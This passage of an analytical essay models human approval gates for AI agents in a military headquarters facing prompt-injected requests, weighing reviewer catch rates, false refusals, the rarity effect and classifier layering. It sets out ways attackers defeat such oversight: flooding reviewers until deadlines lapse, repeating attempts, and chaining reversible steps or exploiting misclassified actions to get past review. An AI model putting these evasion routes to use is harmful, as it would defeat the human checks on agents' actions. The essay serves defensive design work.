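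*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, would cap the amount of work that reaches reviewers. The cap keeps each review thorough but doesn't limit the backlog. By Little's law, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If 1,000 requests were waiting, two officers would need about 4.6 hours to reach a new one.

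*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, adds a deadline for the human's answer, based on how long the action's effects remain reversible. If nobody answers in time, the software refuses the action. An enemy could therefore block a legitimate isolation by overloading the officers until the deadline passes.

### Catches and wrongful refusals

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. If the officers refused the same share, about 4.3 of the 5 injected requests would pass. With the ledger, participants approved 24.2% of harmful requests, and at that rate about 1.2 would pass.

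However, ledger users also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. At 4,995 legitimate requests a day, they would wrongly block about 708. Only about 1 in 190 refusals would stop an illegitimate request.

Refusals would then be nearly useless as an alarm. Investigating each one for ten minutes would take about 119 hours a day, far longer than the reviews themselves. For half of all refusals to be correct at the same catch rate, officers could wrongly refuse only about 1 in 1,300 legitimate requests.

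The officers would probably not keep refusing 708 legitimate requests a day, because their colleagues would complain and they would become more reluctant to refuse anything. The standard statistical model of such judgments has separate parameters for how well a person distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones and how willing she is to refuse. Under this model, if the officers' ability stayed the same but they wrongly refused only 1% of legitimate requests, they would catch about 29% of injected requests instead of 75.8%. They would stop about 50 legitimate actions a day and approve roughly 3.5 of the 5 injected requests.

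### The prevalence effect

Experiments on visual search have found a similar trade-off. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In 2005, vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that false alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that people required more evidence before reporting a target.

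Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during normal work, more than twice the rate in the later session.

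The most extreme data come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) found that detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. Injected requests in the headquarters, at 0.1%, would be in the rarest group. However, the players had nothing at stake, and some of the rare items may also have been less familiar or harder to see.

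The effect also seems to extend to cyberattacks. In a simulated clerical job, participants handled 300 emails, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

The ledger's 75.8% catch rate therefore probably overstates what officers would achieve, because half of the requests in that experiment were harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 at the headquarters. The 13.6% from Anthropic's testers may already reflect some of the effect of rarity, since each tester faced only one dangerous command per session.

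How much the catch rate would fall is uncertain. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift in people's threshold for reporting a target, no consistent change in their ability to distinguish targets, and no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But the shift was larger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and duty officers would seldom get that feedback. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite, applying a category more broadly as examples of it became rarer. Judging a request may be closer to classification than to searching an image. Still, the radiologists missed far more cancers in their normal work, where they also had little immediate feedback, so it would be unwise to count on the lack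 of feedback to keep officers' catch rate from falling.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people disengage from a task when targets are rare. If that is right, asking officers to be more willing to refuse would do little good when they aren't really reading.

Wolfe's group tried several remedies in the laboratory. Most failed, but a short burst of frequent targets with full feedback helped people in a later period when targets were rare. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea on trained screeners, who examined five sets of bags. Only the fourth set contained many weapons. Their detection improved in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More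 Danger to Detect*.

A headquarters could copy this by starting each shift with 20 practice requests, half of them harmful, and telling the officer the right answer after each. At 33 seconds each, the requests would take 11 minutes. Nobody appears to have tested this on people who approve an agent's actions, but it takes little enough time to be worth trying.

### Five tries a day

Even a 75.8% catch rate gives weak protection if the enemy needs only one success. If the five attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

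1 − 0.758⁵ ≈ 0.75

To keep that chance below 5%, officers would need to catch about 99% of injected requests.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because an enemy who had found an attack that works could use it all five times. The 75% figure applies to an enemy who doesn't know which kind of attack will work and tries different kinds.

Suspending the agent after a refusal would give the enemy fewer tries. If the first refusal ended the attack, the enemy's chance of success would fall from 75% to 24%, the chance that the first request passes. But with about 700 wrongful refusals a day, the agents would almost never run unless the headquarters suspended them only for refusals that involve protected servers.

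### Adding a classifier or more reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers caught 6 of those. Adding the testers raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught the commands the classifier missed at the same rate as dangerous commands overall, they would have caught about 16, and the combined share would have been 90.5%.

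People refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it missed. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance if the commands were all different, and it suggests that people and the classifier had trouble with the same ones. If the organizers reused a few commands many times, one confusing command could explain the gap.

At these rates, the headquarters would face 500 injected requests in 100 days. About 55 would get past the classifier alone, and adding human review would reduce that to about 52. If people took 16 seconds per request, the median for a conventional prompt, the reviews would take about 2,300 hours, or nearly 800 hours for each additional injection caught. The classifier would catch fewer injections designed to fool it, so human review might be more useful against a capable enemy.

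The classifier would also make injected requests even rarer among those it passes to officers, about 1 in 9,000, which could strengthen the prevalence effect. Officers could instead review only the requests it blocks. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would block about 20 legitimate requests a day along with 4 or 5 injected ones. Officers could manage that number, and nearly one request in five would be an attack. They could approve most of the legitimate ones, but at the ledger's error rate they would also release about one attack a day that the classifier had stopped. The headquarters should therefore let officers overrule the classifier only where wrongly blocking an action does serious harm.

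Adding human reviewers may not fix the problem either, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that the prevalence effect persisted when researchers pooled several people's judgments. Pooling usually reduced misses, but not in one condition with 10% prevalence, where individuals missed more than half of the targets.

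If three officers each caught 29% of injected requests and voted independently, a majority vote would miss about 80% of them, compared with 71% for one officer. If any one of the three could block a request, they would miss only 36%, but wrongful refusals would rise from 1% to 3%. An approval step with several reviewers should therefore usually require every reviewer to approve a request.

### When a gate is worth its cost

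A gate is worth having for a type of action if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

s × h × L > D + (1 − s) × f × R

Here s is the share of requests that are injected, h is the catch rate, and L is the loss each catch averts. D is the loss from review and delay for each request, f is the wrongful refusal rate, and R is the loss from each wrongful refusal.

The table applies this rule to isolating an ordinary workstation, which someone can reverse by reconnecting it, and to erasing a server, which is irreversible. The catch and refusal rates come from the ledger, and the losses are invented and expressed in minutes of staff time.

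| | Isolating a workstation | Erasing a server |
|---|---|---|
| Share injected (s) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss averted by a catch (L) | 60 | 50,000 |
| Review and delay (D) | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal (R) | 10 | 30 |
| Expected benefit per request | 0.05 | 38 |
| Expected cost per request | 2.4 | 24 |

For the workstation, the gate takes about 50 times as much work as it saves. It would break even only if about 5% of the requests were injected. For the server, the gate is worthwhile if a mistaken erasure would do more harm than losing about 530 hours of work. That threshold is high for an office file server, but not for one that carries air-defense data, where an erasure could lead to deaths.

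The enemy can change s. If the headquarters stops reviewing workstation isolations, attackers will have a reason to use them more, so the headquarters will still need an automatic limit on how many machines the agents can isolate at once.

The delay also depends on how many other requests are in the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the cost of sending work to human reviewers as a fixed amount per task plus a congestion cost that rises faster as the queue grows. Removing thousands of workstation requests would therefore lower the congestion cost of the remaining reviews, even if those reviews didn't change.

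### Reviewing only 50 irreversible requests

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 daily requests are for irreversible actions, and officers review only those. *SARC* recommends sorting requests by type of action, because one agent may handle both harmless and consequential work. A possible model is Anthropic's severity scale for reviewing past sessions, which runs from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company.

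Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as the command. Isolating an air-defense server belongs with the irreversible actions because, although reconnecting it might take seconds, nobody can reverse the effects of ten minutes offline during an air raid.

At 6.4 minutes each, 50 independent checks would take a little over five hours a day. One officer on duty at a time would be busy 22% of the time, and the average wait would be under two minutes. Reviewing everything with the ledger would have taken 46 hours. In that time, the headquarters could take 55 minutes over each of the 50 requests, long enough to phone the server's crew, consult a separate sensor and have a second officer look for reasons to refuse. At the ledger's rate, officers would wrongly refuse about seven legitimate requests a day, few enough for someone to re-examine each one.

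A shorter queue doesn't by itself make attacks a larger share of the requests officers review. If the enemy injected all types of request equally often, only one injected request would reach the officers every 20 days, which is still about 1 in 1,000 of the requests they review. If the enemy concentrated on irreversible actions, all five injected requests might be among the 50, and officers would have more reason to stay alert.

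Nobody would review the other 4,950 requests before they ran. If nearly all the injected requests were among them and the classifier missed 11%, about one would succeed every two days. The headquarters would have to notice the damage and undo it, so it would need records the agents can't alter and staff who look for unexplained changes.

Sorting mistakes would be more dangerous. If 1% of the 4,950 actions the software labeled reversible were actually irreversible, about 50 irreversible actions a day would go ahead unreviewed, the same number the officers would review. An enemy would look for those mistakes, and could also combine several reversible steps into an irreversible result, as with the relocated air-defense feed. The software should send any action it can't confidently classify to an officer, though this would lengthen the queue.

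### The most influential assumptions

The staffing figures are fairly reliable, because they depend only on the number of requests and the time each one takes. The share of true catches among refusals depends heavily on the invented number of attacks. With 50 injected requests a day instead of 5, about 1 refusal in 20 would be a true catch, and investigating refusals would make much more sense.

The mix of attacks matters as much as their number. If two of the five injected requests were planted premises that no officer could detect from the screen, and the other three passed at the ledger's rate, about 2.7 would pass instead of 1.2. Checking requests against outside evidence could lower that number, but none of the studies measured by how much.

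The catch rate is the most influential assumption, since the available figures range from 13.6% to 75.8% and neither comes from military officers. A headquarters could measure its own catch rate by planting harmless test requests that look like attacks. Five a day would give 150 in a month, enough to estimate a catch rate near 75% to within about seven percentage points. The tests might not make officers more vigilant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners detected no more cancers with inserted test cases than when two people screened each image, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn. But the tests would show commanders how much protection the gate gives, if they were as hard to recognize as a real enemy's requests.
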